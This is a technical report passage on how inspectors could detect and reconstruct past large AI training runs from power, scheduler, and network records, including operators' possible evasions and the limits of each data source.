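These results require a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each reading over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second had almost the same effect, even with 20 readings a second, because each average then covered about one whole cycle. Many meters also filter out frequencies too high for their sampling rate, and such a meter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

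Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways to hide the line, such as adding random pauses between iterations or raising the power during the exchange phase. Most barely affected the tracker. The exception was varying the amount of work per iteration so much that no regular period remained. The strongest version of this hid up to 73% of five-minute windows from the tracker. But by combining the weak evidence from many windows over a full day, the tracker still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

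Varying the work this way doesn't slow the chips, but it makes training less efficient. In tests with a small language model, training needed 93–267% more compute to reach the same loss (the measure of error that training reduces). If the lower figure held for the example run, hiding the rhythm would extend the run from 58.5 days to about 113 and nearly double the energy recorded by the utility's meter.

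All of these traces are synthetic. Ko and Zhu took the parameters for training from published measurements, but they couldn't test the model quantitatively because companies keep facility-scale data private. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and haven't compared it with real traces. The 96% therefore shows that the tracker works if real facilities resemble the simulation.

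Loads other than training can also produce the line. The team simulated five, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle, inference requests arriving in regular bursts, and a power controller that oscillates. They tested three classifiers that use more features of the trace than the tracker does, and each labeled all five loads as training at least 97% of the time. Legitimate inference can also be periodic, for example when servers process a large batch of documents offline. A line in a stored trace is good evidence of a large synchronized job, but the inspector would need other records to establish that the job was training.

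### Experiments on single GPUs

Two experiments used a current probe clamped around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, at 10 million samples a second. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before.

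A single GPU has no partners to exchange gradients with, so identifying training from its power trace cannot rely on that exchange. Kimpson and colleagues found that the cadence of a lone A100 changed its power by only about 0.4%. The most recognizable feature in Gargiulo and Kulp's traces was the optimizer update, which depends mainly on memory speed and appears as a brief dip in power.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, each of which reduced training speed by 28–69%. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the others. It detected at least 99% of the training traces under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth, which mixed inference with occasional updates to a small add-on to the model. Adding a rule to detect the optimizer's dip raised this to at least 98%.

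*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tested whether the current looked like the work the operator had declared. The monitor learned only from recordings of the declared work, without any examples of training. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current and, on the test day, hid episodes of training inside declared inference. The shortest of the 188 usable episodes lasted about five seconds. The monitor detected all 188, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

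The method fails if the reference is wrong. When Kimpson left a declared activity out of the reference, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, so an inspector would notice the mistake. When the reference contained training, the monitor could miss hidden training and stay quiet on declared work. Adding just 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold reduced detection of the best-hidden run to zero.

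An inspector studying an old trace would struggle to get a reliable reference to compare it with. The operator controlled the chips when the trace was made, and a new recording may not match the old conditions. Kimpson found that a short reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of ordinary inference recorded on other days. The mismatch could be worse after several months.

The more basic obstacle is that nobody makes such recordings in normal operation. Kimpson's probe took about 200,000 samples a second. At two bytes each, that is 35 GB a day for one GPU, or 1.7 million GB a day for the 50,000 chips of the example run. These experiments are useful for designing future monitors, but an inspector looking into a past run would have to rely on slower recordings of the whole facility. (Classifiers that read the chips' own telemetry need a stored history as well.)

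### What averaging does to a one-second cycle

A one-minute average of a one-second cycle covers 60 full cycles, so every reading comes out nearly the same. If a meter averages over τ seconds, it multiplies the size of a regular swing at frequency f by

|sin(π × f × τ) / (π × f × τ)|

Averaging a 1 Hz power swing over half a second preserves 64% of the swing, and averaging it over one second preserves none. Longer averages preserve at most 1 / (π × f × τ) of the swing, where f is its frequency and τ is the averaging time. At 1 Hz, this limit is 0.53% for one minute and 0.035% for 15 minutes.

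Suppose the example run's load swings by 20 MW in each iteration. One-minute averages would reduce the swing to at most 0.11 MW, and 15-minute averages to at most 7 kW, on a total load of 70 MW. Ordinary changes in the cooling load would be much larger. The readings would also be too far apart to show a one-second period, so whatever remained of the swing would look like a slow drift, and no later analysis could recover the cadence.

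A one-minute record could still contain a cruder sign of synchronized work, which is a large drop in power when the whole job stops. According to *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026), training jobs ramp between peak and idle power when they start, stop, save a checkpoint or fail. A fault in one important component can stop all 50,000 chips of the example run, cutting the load from 70 MW to 15 MW within seconds. If the job restarts ten minutes later, the drop is obvious in one-minute data and still visible in 15-minute data. In an inference service split into independent groups, the same kind of fault would stop only one group.

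Several sudden drops in the whole hall's power draw, each followed by a quick recovery, would suggest that the hall was running one very large job. This inference is based on how synchronous training works and has not been tested. A large scientific simulation that failed repeatedly could produce the same pattern.

### Which instruments keep a fast record

Fast facility-level recordings are rare because operators have little use for them, since they need power readings mainly to prevent overloads and pay bills. The recordings would take little storage space. Twenty readings a second, at four bytes each, add up to 400 MB over the example run's 58.5 days.

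A modern data center can take frequent power readings and still fail to record the cadence. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data center with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. Its rack power supplies produce a reading every tenth of a second but average the readings over one second, and the monitoring system logs a value only every few seconds. The averaging nearly erases a 1 Hz cycle, and the logging rate is too low for the tracker. In the simulation, detection at one reading every two seconds was no better than chance.

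Power-quality meters, which utilities and operators use to investigate voltage problems, measure much faster. They commonly save a short burst of detailed data when the voltage crosses a limit and otherwise keep summaries of one to ten minutes. Some of these summaries include the minimum, maximum and average power in each interval. If the meter calculates the minimum and maximum from readings a fraction of a second long, they preserve the size of the swing but not its timing. An inspector should ask for these values, because a 20 MW gap between them in every minute for eight weeks would be hard to explain as ordinary inference.

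Fault recorders on the grid keep records too short to show that the work was training. EPRI (2024), a power-industry research institute, compared recorder rules for solar, wind and battery plants and gives a record length of about two seconds. That would cover two iterations of the example run, and the fault itself may have disturbed the load during them.

Dynamic disturbance recorders are much better suited to the tracker because they follow slower swings in power and can record continuously. EPRI gives a retention period of 20 calendar days for their data. The draft US standard for data centers borrows language from the same rules, according to Meier, so it may lead to a similar period. With 20 days of retention, an inspector who arrived five days after a pause could obtain the last 15 days of the run, or about 4,300 five-minute windows. Twenty days after the pause, the owner could have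 deleted all the data from the run, so the inspector should ask early for the data to be preserved.

Most existing sites may not have such a recorder for years. A draft timetable that Wharton presented in July (*Project 2026-02 Outreach*, 2026) would require disturbance monitoring at half of existing sites within three years and at all of them by January 2032.

Phasor measurement units on the grid are another possible source. They record voltage and current with precise time stamps, typically 30 to 60 times a second according to GE Vernova's *PMU disturbance recording*. That is more than fast enough for the tracker if a unit measures the line feeding the data center. Utilities own most of these units and decide how long to keep the data, so the data center's operator can't easily alter it.

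A large enough swing can also reach recorders far away. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* describes a 2019 case in which a steam turbine in Florida caused a 200 MW oscillation at 0.25 Hz that was still 50 MW in New England. The example run's swing is a tenth as large and probably faster, so distant recorders might show nothing or fail to identify the source. A recorder at the site's substation would give much stronger evidence.

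| Recorder | What it usually keeps | Retention | Can it show the cadence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | 15-minute averages | probably two years or more (Texas) | no |
| Rack power supplies at Meta | one-second averages, logged every few seconds | unpublished | no |
| Power-quality meter | triggered bursts, and summaries of 1–10 minutes | owner's choice | no, but minimum and maximum values may show the swing |
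| Fault recorder | about two seconds after a trigger | 20 days under comparable rules | no, the record is too short |
| Dynamic disturbance recorder | continuous readings, in many designs | 20 days under comparable rules | yes |
| Phasor measurement unit | 30–60 readings a second | utility's choice | yes, if it measures the site's supply |

Even with a suitable recording, the inspector must decide what score counts as suspicious. Kimpson and colleagues suggest setting the threshold from the facility's own traces during periods known to be free of training. For an old recording, the inspector could set it from data collected after monitoring began, if the equipment and the ordinary workload hadn't changed much.

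### Smoothing the load

Operators have good reasons unrelated to inspections for removing the line. Large, regular swings in power demand can damage generators and destabilize the grid. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that some data center projects have been turned down because of the instability that training can cause. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes grid-connection requirements that limit how strongly a site's demand may oscillate.

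Meta smooths the load with a small program that runs meaningless arithmetic when the training job leaves a GPU partly idle, drawing up to about 800 W per chip. Ardestani and colleagues report that the program removed the training pulses from the cluster's power completely and slowed the job by less than 3%. Since the smoothing happens inside the chip, moving the meter closer would not reveal the pulses.

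This result appears to conflict with the simulation, in which the tracker caught every run that filled in the low-power phase, but the smoothing methods and tests differed. Ardestani and colleagues judged the pulses from a plot of the power and did not run a line tracker on the smoothed trace, so a weak line might remain that the plot doesn't show. An inspector can't assume that the tracker would work on such a trace until someone tests it.

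Batteries and filters outside the chip can also smooth the power draw. EasyRider is a design for a rack power supply that spreads abrupt changes over thirty seconds or more, which would nearly eliminate a one-second cycle. If the example run's compute phase lasts 0.65 seconds of each one-second iteration, flattening its 20 MW swing takes only about 1.3 kWh of storage across the whole hall. The harder requirement is that the storage must charge and discharge millions of times, at up to 13 MW.

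A single large battery for the site may be less effective. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) cites a finding that one common type compensates for only 40–60% of the fluctuations. The remaining fluctuations would probably be enough for the tracker, because detection fell by at most two percentage points when Kimpson and colleagues removed half of the signal around the cadence.

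A missing line is therefore weak evidence that no training took place, especially at a site with rack-level or software smoothing. But smoothing can itself leave evidence. A battery that flattens the load has to charge and discharge at the training cadence, so a high-rate log of the battery's power would contain the line missing from the main meter. Software smoothing leaves no such log, but an environment variable turns on Meta's program, and the operator's saved job settings might include that variable. An ordinary inference service would have little reason to set it.

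## What do job schedulers and cluster-management systems record?

The scheduler's records usually show both when a hall was busy and whose work kept it busy, while electricity records show only when. A user submits a job, which is a program and a request for hardware. The job waits in a queue until enough servers, or nodes, are free. The scheduler then starts the program on those nodes and releases them when it ends. With eight H100s per node, the example run would occupy 6,250 nodes at once.

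### The record of a single job

Slurm, a free scheduler that the company SchedMD maintains, runs many research clusters and some AI companies' clusters. It can write a record of every job to an accounting database. SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual page for the command that reads this database, lists more than 100 fields. These matter most to an inspector:

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| User and account | who ran the job, and which account Slurm charged for it |
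| Submit, start and end | times to the second |
| Node list and allocated resources | the name of every node, and the number of chips if the site has set Slurm to count them |
| State and exit code | how the job ended |
| Failed node | the node whose failure killed the job |
| Restarts | how many times Slurm put the job back in the queue |
| Submit line and working directory | the full command that submitted the job, and the folder it ran in |
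| Consumed energy | joules, if the site collects them |

The job's state shows how it ended. "Completed" means every process finished without an error, "node fail" means a hardware failure stopped the job, and "cancelled" means a user or administrator stopped it. Slurm can also show the ID of the user who cancelled a job.

If the operator hasn't edited the record, an inspector can use these fields to calculate the chip-hours in a compute balance. The example run's 70 million chip-hours would appear under one account.

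However, the record doesn't show what the program computed. Balamurugan and Bush (2026), in *OmniPilot*, collected the histories of about 500,000 jobs on a Harvard AI cluster to learn how fast different language models ran there. They had Slurm's database and a tool that adds per-job statistics, such as how busy each GPU was. They could identify only 903 jobs as probable uses of vLLM, a common inference program. The database held utilization and exit states, but not the model, its number format or its speed.

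Per-job statistics can also mislead. The Harvard monitoring system samples each GPU once a minute, and an average over a whole job includes the idle minutes while the software loads. When Balamurugan and Bush counted only the time spent serving requests, average power rose from 132 to 189 watts.

For privacy reasons, they did not read the job scripts, the files of commands that users submit. An inspector could learn much more from the scripts. Slurm can store each job's script and environment variables, such as the one that turns on Meta's power smoothing, but only if the site has enabled these options.

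The example run would stand out by its size alone on a cluster like Harvard's, where single-GPU jobs account for 81% of demand. A company that regularly trains large models runs many big jobs, so the inspector would have to compare each one with what the company declared.

### How long the records last

Slurm never deletes job records by default, according to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*. To keep the database small, a site can set an age at which Slurm deletes them, but Slurm keeps no copy unless the site has also turned on archiving. If the site doesn't choose a folder for the archive, the files go to /tmp, which many Linux systems empty automatically.

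*SlurmDB Archive settings?* (Edmon, 2022) describes a site at Harvard that moves records from the live database to archive files after six months. When the purge period is set in months, Slurm purges at the start of each month, so a job that ended on March 10 would stay in the live database until October 1. An inspector should therefore ask for the archive files as well as the database.

Slurm also adds up usage by account, and a separate setting controls when it deletes these totals. A site could purge its job records after a month and still have totals showing that one account used 1.2 million chip-hours a day in April and May. The inspector would no longer know which nodes ran the job or how it ended, but could still ask the account's owner what the chips were used for.

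Some sites have no job history. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* explains that Slurm records nothing until the site configures accounting, and that a site can enforce usage limits without storing any job information. Nielsen (2024), in *Please remove AccountingStorageType=accounting_storage/none from configuration examples*, pointed out that Slurm's example configuration had accounting switched off, which SchedMD has since fixed. Stored scripts may also disappear before the job records do, because recent versions of Slurm can purge them separately, according to a post on Slurm's mailing list, *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*.

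Kubernetes, the other widely used system, manages containers, which are packages holding a program and the software it depends on. Its main database describes what should be running and what is running now, so it is a poor source of history. Kubernetes also produces events, which are short notices that it has placed a container on a node, for example, or failed to start one. But it keeps them for one hour by default, according to *kube-apiserver*, the manual page for its central server.

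The audit log is much more useful because it can show who asked Kubernetes to create or delete a job, and when. Kubernetes writes this log to a file only if the operator has specified one, and the operator also decides how many days to keep it. Some operators send the audit events to a separate system, which may keep them longer.

Many clusters also run Prometheus, a monitoring database that collects readings from every server at regular intervals. Prometheus' *Storage* gives a default retention period of 15 days. Keeping readings longer would take little storage. If a site collected 50 readings a minute from each of 50,000 chips, at two bytes per reading, the readings for the whole example run would take up about 420 GB. Some sites keep readings for longer than the default. A university computing center in Göttingen, Germany, had 353 days of readings from some of its GPU nodes, at ten-minute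 intervals.

| Record | Default retention | What the site can change |
|---|---|---|
| Slurm job records, once accounting is on | unlimited | purge after a set number of hours, days or months, with or without an archive |
| Slurm usage totals | unlimited | a separate purge setting |
| Kubernetes events | one hour | any period |
| Kubernetes audit log | none, because logging is off | file location, age limit, copies to another system |
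| Prometheus readings | 15 days | any age or size limit, copies to another system |

With these defaults, an inspector who arrived 30 days after a pause would find the complete job history at a Slurm site and almost nothing at a Kubernetes site.

### Records around the scheduler

*When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) describes a script at the Göttingen center that checks each node's processor cores, memory, network connections and GPUs every 30 minutes. If anything is missing, Slurm stops sending jobs to the node, and the monitoring system records the change. Slurm can also store such node events in its own database, where it keeps them indefinitely by default.

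People leave traces in other systems when they start, watch and repair a run. The table describes common practice, which varies between sites.

| Record | What a large training run adds | Who else may have a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication log | logins by the engineers who run and repair the job | a company that provides the login service |
| Container registry, a store of software packages | the training software, with upload and download dates | a cloud company that hosts the registry |
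| Experiment tracker | settings, step count and the error at each step | a company that hosts the tracker |
| Repair ticket | node, fault and date | a maintenance contractor |
| Spare-part return | serial number, fault and date | the maker of the server or chip |

The experiment tracker would be the best evidence of training. Engineers use it to plot the model's error, which falls over millions of training steps, and inference produces no such curve. But an operator trying to hide a training run would probably host the tracker on its own servers, where it could delete the data.

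Records of returned parts are less informative but harder to get rid of, because the manufacturer keeps its own file. To claim a replacement under warranty, the operator has to give the manufacturer the serial number and usually a description of the fault. A large number of returned GPUs would indicate a large, busy cluster, but not whether it was used for training or inference, since both wear out chips.

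Operators also sometimes share monitoring data with other organizations. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of model training on 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, relied on a system that shared measurements between organizations. When a customer rents the chips, the rental company's files are another source. Heim, Fist and colleagues write in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that such companies have at least billing information and can access basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. However, some leading AI companies run their own data centers, so their billing records are internal.

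### A long run as a chain of jobs

A synchronized run stops whenever a component it needs fails. Meta's training of Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. *MoFa* (2025), a study of training performance, reports that 419 of these were unexpected, about one every three hours, and the rest were planned.

That is one unexpected interruption per 2,100 chip-days. At the same rate, the example run would have about 1,400 interruptions, or one an hour. Better hardware or software may have lowered the rate since then, but even a quarter of that rate would mean about 350 interruptions.

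Newer studies confirm that failures remain common but don't give a comparable rate for a frontier-scale run. *From Detection to Recovery* analyzed 73 days of operational logs and describes hardware failures every few hours as a basic feature of large-scale training. The nodes that operators had to exclude from its 63-node cluster were concentrated in a few places. In Göttingen, Bidollahkhani and colleagues found that one node lost contact with its GPUs three times in ten months.

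In a scheduler's database, a run with this many failures looks like a long chain of nearly identical jobs. The following invented records show part of the example run, with the same user, folder and number of nodes each time:

| Attempt | Start | End | State | Failed node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 601 | 08:04 | 09:31 | node fail | n0417 |
| 602 | 09:38 | 10:02 | node fail | n2208 |
| 603 | 10:10 | 11:25 | node fail | n0417 |
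| 604 | 11:29 | 12:21 | cancelled by user 1044 | none |

An inspector can check such a chain against other records. Node n0417 failed twice in two hours, so it should have a repair ticket. One-minute readings should also show a drop in the hall's power between 09:31 and 09:38. If hundreds of restarts match hundreds of drops, the jobs very probably used most of the hall's chips, regardless of how the operator labels the jobs. As with the power drops alone, a large scientific simulation could produce the same pattern, but an inference service rarely would.

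The scheduler may record far fewer jobs than the run had failures. *MoFa* describes recovery at several levels, and for the mildest faults the system restarts the affected processes on the same nodes. The scheduler then records one continuous job, and the restart appears only in the training program's own logs.

An inspector who accepts the command's defaults could also miss most of the chain. Slurm keeps the same job number when it requeues a job, and SchedMD notes that a search normally returns only the latest record for each number. By default, the search also covers only the current day, the current cluster and, for ordinary users, their own jobs. An operator could run the standard command in front of an inspector and show an almost empty list without altering anything. To avoid this, the inspector needs administrator rights and has to request earlier dates, all clusters and duplicate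 records.

### What a pause or a relocation adds

In the invented records, attempt 604 marks the pause. All 6,250 nodes become free almost simultaneously, Slurm lists no failed node, and no similar job follows. After a breakdown, one node stays out of service while the others return to work within minutes. A power cut or cooling failure can also free thousands of nodes at once, but it would leave many node faults and repair tickets from the same hour.

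The job's final state is less revealing, because Slurm marks a job "completed" whether training finished or the engineers let the program save a checkpoint and exit normally. To tell a pause from a finished run, the inspector needs to know how far training was supposed to go. The job script or experiment tracker may contain the planned number of steps. If the plan was for five million steps and the last one recorded is 2.5 million, the operator probably stopped early, but it may have abandoned the run because the model was disappointing rather than paused it.

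Before a run is relocated, a small job at the first site might copy the checkpoint to an outgoing server. At the second site, engineers would probably create accounts, upload the training software to a container registry and run short tests on growing numbers of nodes before starting the full job. The tracker there would begin at step 2.5 million instead of zero, which is hard to explain unless the model was partly trained elsewhere.

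The two halves may be in the same database. SchedMD notes that one accounting server can collect records from several clusters, and a company with many sites has good reason to set it up that way. An inspector at the first site should therefore ask which clusters report to its database, because the answer could reveal a site the operator never declared.

### Detecting a run split into smaller jobs

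An operator can also divide a run so that no single job looks large enough to matter. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) calls this compute structuring, after the splitting of bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. The pieces may run one after another, or side by side under different accounts or at different cloud companies. The operator may also disguise them as inference or non-AI work.

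Their method assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, and that these companies check their customers' identities and share basic data on large jobs. It first classifies each job by its total operations, its operations per second, and the bandwidth between its nodes. A job that exceeds all three thresholds counts as training, and a job that exceeds only one or two counts as potential training. Where the law sets a limit of 10^26 operations, they suggest a threshold of 10^24 for single jobs, to detect larger runs that have been split up.

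The second step combines a customer's suspicious jobs:

1. Take every time interval between the customer's first job and the last.
2. Add up the operations of jobs that ran one after another.
3. Add up the operations of jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
4. Add up both kinds together.
5. Flag the customer for inspection if any total exceeds the legal limit, or if its average speed exceeds the speed threshold.

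The method relies mainly on its speed threshold. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that anyone staying below it would need three to four years to train a frontier model, by which time the model would be out of date. Completing 10^26 operations in three years takes about 10^18 operations a second, the peak speed of roughly 1,070 H100s. Hardware failures alone would cut the example run into pieces averaging less than 10^23 useful operations, well under the threshold for a single job. But each piece would run on 50,000 chips, so the method would flag it for its speed.

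The method would also flag any other customer with more than about 1,070 busy H100s, including an honest inference service, because that many chips exceed the speed threshold. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because only a few companies operate at this scale and inspecting them is affordable. Since any busy hall of 50,000 chips would exceed the threshold, the method adds little for an inspector already inside one. It could be more useful for finding where a relocated run went. If the operator divided the run among ten clusters of 5,000 chips, each would still reach nearly five times the speed threshold.

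Seferis and Fist explain why the method should catch each possible evasion, but they didn't test it on any job records, so its error rates are unknown. They note that public cluster datasets don't represent frontier training. Their argument about disguises is fairly convincing, since an operator can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the computation that training needs.

The method adds up each customer's jobs separately, so an operator can still defeat it by renting chips through apparently unrelated companies, unless the identity checks connect them. The method also depends on parallel pieces exchanging a lot of data. Experiments on small models have cut that exchange about 500-fold, and Seferis and Fist concede that the method would fail if frontier models could be trained with almost none.

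An inspector could apply the same calculations to old Slurm records, which contain the times and chip counts. The standard fields don't include the bandwidth between nodes or the data exchanged between jobs, so those figures would have to come from network records. If the operator runs its own data center, there is no cloud company to vouch for the job list.

### Records that go missing by accident

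Sites lose records even when they aren't hiding anything. SchedMD warns that if Slurm's accounting server is down for long enough, the queue of unsent records fills up and Slurm starts to drop them. Prometheus doesn't replicate its local data, so a failed disk can destroy the only copy. A GPU stops reporting when it loses contact with its server, so readings from around a failure, often the ones an investigator most wants, may be missing.

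The study of the Göttingen center suggests how large these gaps can be. Bidollahkhani and colleagues matched 69 GPU incidents in a list that staff had kept since January 2025, but had complete telemetry archives for only 15. The other 54 lacked usable archives, even though the center was cooperating and its own staff did the research. The paper doesn't explain why, and it describes the 15 as those obtained "so far", so some of the missing data may still exist.

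Dates in the list were unreliable too. Some were the day of the fault, and others were the day somebody noticed it, so a Saturday failure might be listed under Monday. The team had to work out the real time from changes in node status, and discarded an incident if it found no such change on the listed day or in the three days before.

Suppose an honest site lacks the relevant archive 78% of the time, as in this study, and a site hiding a run always lacks it. A missing archive is then only 1.28 times as likely at a site hiding a run as at an honest one, a figure called the likelihood ratio. An inspector who began with even odds would raise the probability of a hidden run to 56%. If honest sites lacked the archive only 10% of the time, the ratio would be 10 and the probability would rise to 91%. The inspector therefore needs to know how often this particular site loses data, and can estimate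 this from gaps in its records from undisputed periods.

Retention settings delete the oldest records first, so they can't explain a job database that is complete for March and July but empty for April to June. A long outage could, but the staff would have noticed one that lasted three months, and there should be tickets about it.

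## What do network records show, and what does moving a run add to them?

An operator can enter a training job in the scheduler under any name, but the chips still have to exchange their gradients over the network. The switches count this traffic, and the counts can show whether thousands of chips were working on one job. Moving the run creates more traffic if the operator sends the checkpoint over the outside network.

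### Traffic inside and outside the data center

The internal network, which here includes the links to storage, has far more capacity than the connections to the outside world. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, compares the two for a unit of 256 Nvidia GPUs, whose links to neighboring units can carry about 200 terabits a second. If the unit served a language model at full capacity, its answers would take up less than 1 gigabit a second on the outside connections. Scaled up to the example run's 50,000 chips, the answers would take up about 150 gigabits a second.

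Training needs so much internal capacity because the chips exchange gradients in every iteration. The example run has a trillion parameters, so one full set of gradients is 2 TB at two bytes each. If the chips form 250 groups of 200, with a complete copy of the model in each group, a common method of averaging has each group send about twice the size of the gradients per iteration. That is 4 TB per group, or 20 GB per chip. At one iteration a second, each chip sends 160 gigabits a second, and about 100 petabytes (PB, a thousand terabytes) over the whole run.

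This traffic is also very regular. The number of parameters stays the same, so the chips send the same amount over the same links in every iteration. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) reports that skipping stretches of steady traffic would make a simulation of one type of language model 120 times faster, with an average error of only 1% in the transfer times.

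During inference, the copies of a model don't exchange gradients, but the chips in the group that holds each copy can still send each other a lot of data. An inspector should therefore look at the traffic between groups, which passes through the higher levels of switches, rather than at a single server.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the network traffic of training and inference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did this work with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. A training node that sends and receives a full set of gradients every ten seconds moves roughly 10^11 bytes a second. Inference on 72 GPUs that each process 10,000 tokens a second needs about 10^6 bytes a second, 100,000 times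 less.

They found a similar ratio in an experiment on two servers with two A100s each. Training averaged about 1 GB a second between the servers, and inference averaged about 10 kB a second. Image generation was the heaviest inference workload, peaking at 700 kB a second.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin want to use this difference to prevent training by capping traffic between groups of chips at around 1 MB a second. An inspector could also use it to recognize past training if somebody kept the byte counts. Averaging removes far less of the evidence here than it does in power records. A five-minute total hides the individual iterations but preserves the amount of data, which in the example run is 6 TB per chip, more than independent copies of a model would need to exchange.

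But their experiment was small, and production inference spreads each model over many more servers. Some training, such as reinforcement learning and fine-tuning methods that change only a small fraction of the parameters, also produces less traffic. Loading a model onto the chips exceeds the proposed cap too, but only briefly and in one direction. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test non-AI work such as weather simulation, which can also involve heavy, regular exchanges. Sustained traffic between groups is therefore good evidence that the hall wasn't just serving customers, but it doesn't prove that the job was AI training.

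### What switches and network managers keep

Every switch port counts the bytes and packets that pass through it and the errors that occur. Error counts are poor evidence of the work, because both heavy use and a dirty connector raise them. Byte counts are much more useful, but a switch usually loses them when it resets or loses power. The values can also jump when the management system restarts, and the standard for these counters, *The Interfaces Group MIB* (McCloghrie and Kastenholz, 2000), includes a field for the time of such breaks. If every switch in a hall restarted the day before an inspection, the inspector could at least establish that, although routine maintenance might explain the restarts.

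An administrator can also clear the counters without a restart. Nvidia's *Monitoring Interfaces and Transceivers with NVUE* describes a single command that does this for every port on some of the company's switches. A Dell manual describes a similar command that resets the displayed counts but not the ones that monitoring programs read through SNMP, a standard protocol for querying network equipment. An inspector should therefore ask for both sets of counts.

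Even an intact counter gives only a total, without dates. The history is kept by the system that reads the counters. Nvidia sells one such program, called UFM, for InfiniBand, a type of network common in AI clusters. According to Nvidia, UFM by default reads every port's bandwidth, congestion and error counters every 30 seconds and saves a history to a database every five minutes. Based on Nvidia's storage figures, the history of the whole example run would take up about 88 GB, so a site would have little need to delete it to save space.

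The default retention period in Nvidia's *UFM Telemetry Documentation* is 100 days. With that setting, an inspector could find records of the entire example run for up to 41 days after the pause, and records of its last days for almost two months after that. Other parts of the system keep data for less time. Nvidia says the Cyber-AI add-on keeps hourly files for 28 days and network layout files for only 24 hours. The manager's own logs rotate daily, and the system deletes them after a set number of rotations, according to Nvidia's UFM manual.

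Flow records are more informative than counters because they list who sent data to whom. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, used them to find performance problems on a platform where customers rent GPUs for training and the provider can't see their programs. Each record contains a start time, the source and destination, the switches involved, the size and the duration. The method has five steps:

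1. Assign two GPUs to the same job if they exchange data.
2. Merge groups of GPUs that occupy exactly the same servers, because the switches don't see traffic inside a server.
3. Divide the traffic between each pair of GPUs into iterations, using the longer gaps.
4. Use the sizes of the transfers to tell pairs that exchange gradients from pairs that pass intermediate results between parts of the model.
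5. Mark the end of each iteration where the gradient exchange ends.

From one minute of network records, the method identified 19 jobs running on 2,880 GPUs, and the staff confirmed these jobs with the users. In five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, it classified every pair correctly. In another 1,024-GPU job, the timeline it reconstructed differed from the training program's own by less than 0.3%.

If an operator had kept even one minute of such records from the example run, an inspector could probably work out how many chips the job used, how the operator divided the model among them, and how long each iteration took. But Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether the method could distinguish training from inference or a scientific simulation.

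Many sites record only a sample of packets, such as one in 10,000, but gradient transfers are large enough to show up anyway. A 1 GB transfer contains about 250,000 packets of 4 kB, so the sample would include about 25 of them. Sampled records would show which chips communicated and roughly how much data they exchanged, but individual iterations would be hard to distinguish.

Hardly anyone keeps complete copies of network traffic for long. Until May 2026, a US government memorandum required civilian agencies to keep them for 72 hours, and only at the highest of its four levels of logging, according to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*.

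The optical modules that turn electrical signals into light may also hold some history, though most of their data are live readings. Nokia's *Digital Diagnostics Monitoring* lists temperature, voltage, laser current and optical power, which a monitoring system can collect. Extreme Networks also lists power-on hours. A patent on uspto.report describes a module that stores operating data and elapsed time in its own permanent memory, but it doesn't show how common such modules are. A power-on reading of 1,400 hours would match the length of the example run, but it would only show how long the module had been running, because the laser normally stays on even when the link carries no data.

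The retention periods for Nvidia's software in this table are its defaults. The other entries describe common practice.

| Record | What it shows | Survives a reboot? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch port counters | total bytes, packets and errors | usually not | until a restart or a clear command |
| UFM telemetry files | each port's traffic over time | yes | 100 days |
| UFM manager logs | changes and faults in the network | yes | a set number of daily rotations |
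| Flow records | who sent how much to whom | yes, on the collecting server | operator's choice |
| Switch event logs | links going up or down, restarts, logins | yes, if the switch sends them to a log server | operator's choice |
| Firewall logs | connections to the outside | yes, if the firewall sends them to a log server | operator's choice |
| Optical module | current readings, sometimes power-on hours | hours only, if the module stores them | as long as the module exists |

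### Training with less communication

An operator can reduce the gradient traffic by letting each group of chips train alone for many iterations before the groups combine their changes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested one such method, DiLoCo, with an exchange every 500 iterations. The data sent between their two servers fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The remaining traffic came in bursts of 150–200 MB a second, still far above the 10 kB of ordinary inference, and their monitor raised an alert.

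The monitor read the counters only every 15 seconds, so an operator might fit the bursts between readings. To guard against this, Sarbakysh and Moskvin also set an alert on the hourly total, at 2 GB. An inspector can use totals from old records in the same way, because a byte counter includes the bursts no matter when the monitoring system reads it.

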